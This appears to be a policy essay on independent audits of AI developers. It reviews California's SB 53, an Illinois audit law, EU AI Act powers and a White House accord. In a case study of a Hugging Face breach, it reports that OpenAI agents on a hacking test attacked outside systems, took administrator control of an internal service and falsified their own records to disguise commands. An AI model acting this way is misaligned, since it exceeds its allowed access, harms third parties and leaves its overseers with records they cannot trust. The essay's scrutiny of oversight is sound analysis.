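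*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The description overstates verification under SB 53, which gives no official a new power to enter a data centre or test a model. The attorney general can subpoena records under other state laws, but would first need a reason to investigate. According to a 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

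Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The developer itself must hire the auditor each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. These rules should catch a negligent company that has stopped following its own procedures. But the developer pays the auditor and writes the framework it is audited against, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

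Other states are starting to regulate the auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on these bills, describes two new California measures in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One asks a state agency to develop standards for AI auditors, and the other bars anyone not on a state register from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a commission to recommend a licensing system. Registration could remove incompetent auditors, but it won't make an auditor independent of the company that hired it.

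The EU's rules come closest to allowing for a developer that won't cooperate. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

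A developer could still deceive evaluators despite these powers. A request for access must state its purpose and set a deadline, so the company knows what the evaluators are looking for and has time to prepare. Neither article provides for unannounced visits or compelled interviews, or explains how evaluators should check that they have received the right model. The Commission could ask for a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights when it sends the request, then check it against the model in public use.

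The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies most heavily on the company's good faith. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. They agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

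Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. The companies' minimum standards for their own controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on time may start work before there is a standard to audit against. A company that lied about catastrophic risk when describing such an audit might still break SB 53, so the accord could give California's attorney general more statements to check.

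### The Hugging Face inquiry

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much outsiders can learn when a company invites them in, and what they still have to take on trust. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the breach happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July.

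Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An inquiry therefore depended on OpenAI agreeing to one.

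METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of an inquiry at OpenAI. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had six days at OpenAI's offices. Most of the seven agreed questions were about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the models' behavior, and chose the dates the inquiry covered.

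The investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI's own report includes some awkward facts about these subjects. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an earlier run of the same hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July.

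OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its report. It also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings. But METR did not see the report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims, so readers have to rely on OpenAI and an adviser it chose for the part that reflects worst on the company.

Within its scope, the inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that around 700 of them joined the attack. Some had practised falsifying their own records by making one command look like another. The investigators found falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of the falsifications were small and obvious. An auditor may therefore need to distrust the records even when the developer is honest, because the models may have altered them.

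The inquiry also nearly relied on a much poorer sample. The original plan was for a two-day visit, and OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

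That was a sensible way to find accidental gaps, but it would be weaker against deliberate concealment. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so it could have removed the same agents from each. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and the company said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Nothing suggests that this biased the results, but a distrustful auditor would repeat some of the analysis with another company's model.

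OpenAI could redact the report, but not its high-level scope and terms. The investigators could state whether a redaction mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report said so. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

METR acknowledges that the investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it shows that refusing a fee does not make an auditor fully independent. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about this, because they would not depend on invitations.

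### Objections from audit firms and civil society

Audit firms complain that the White House accord does not say who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it does not specify what qualifications assessors need, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same pledge with audits of very different quality, and a firm might assess controls it had helped design. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, submit to independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, be accredited.

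Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain customers from such rules. The criticism of the accord is still fair, but accreditation is a less convincing remedy because it does little about who pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's leading accounting firms when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen's collapse as proof that auditors have a reputation to protect. But the threat of ruin did not prevent the bad audits, and investors had already lost their money by the time the firm collapsed.

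Some civil-society groups worry that audits will mainly benefit the companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. This is a good argument against letting the developer set the scope, as OpenAI largely did in the Hugging Face inquiry, but a weaker one against audits in general, because without them the public would have to rely on the company's word.

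Others object to voluntary rules and secrecy. In June 2026, the White House ordered a voluntary federal review of advanced models. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the order but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). In September, a letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy group, asked the president to release the framework for those reviews. A government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could still publish who does the testing, what access the testers get and what happens if a model fails.

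Voluntary commitments can also fail after an audit finds a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower. A regulator could find out which problems were fixed by requiring a written response to every serious finding and sending the auditor back to check the fix.
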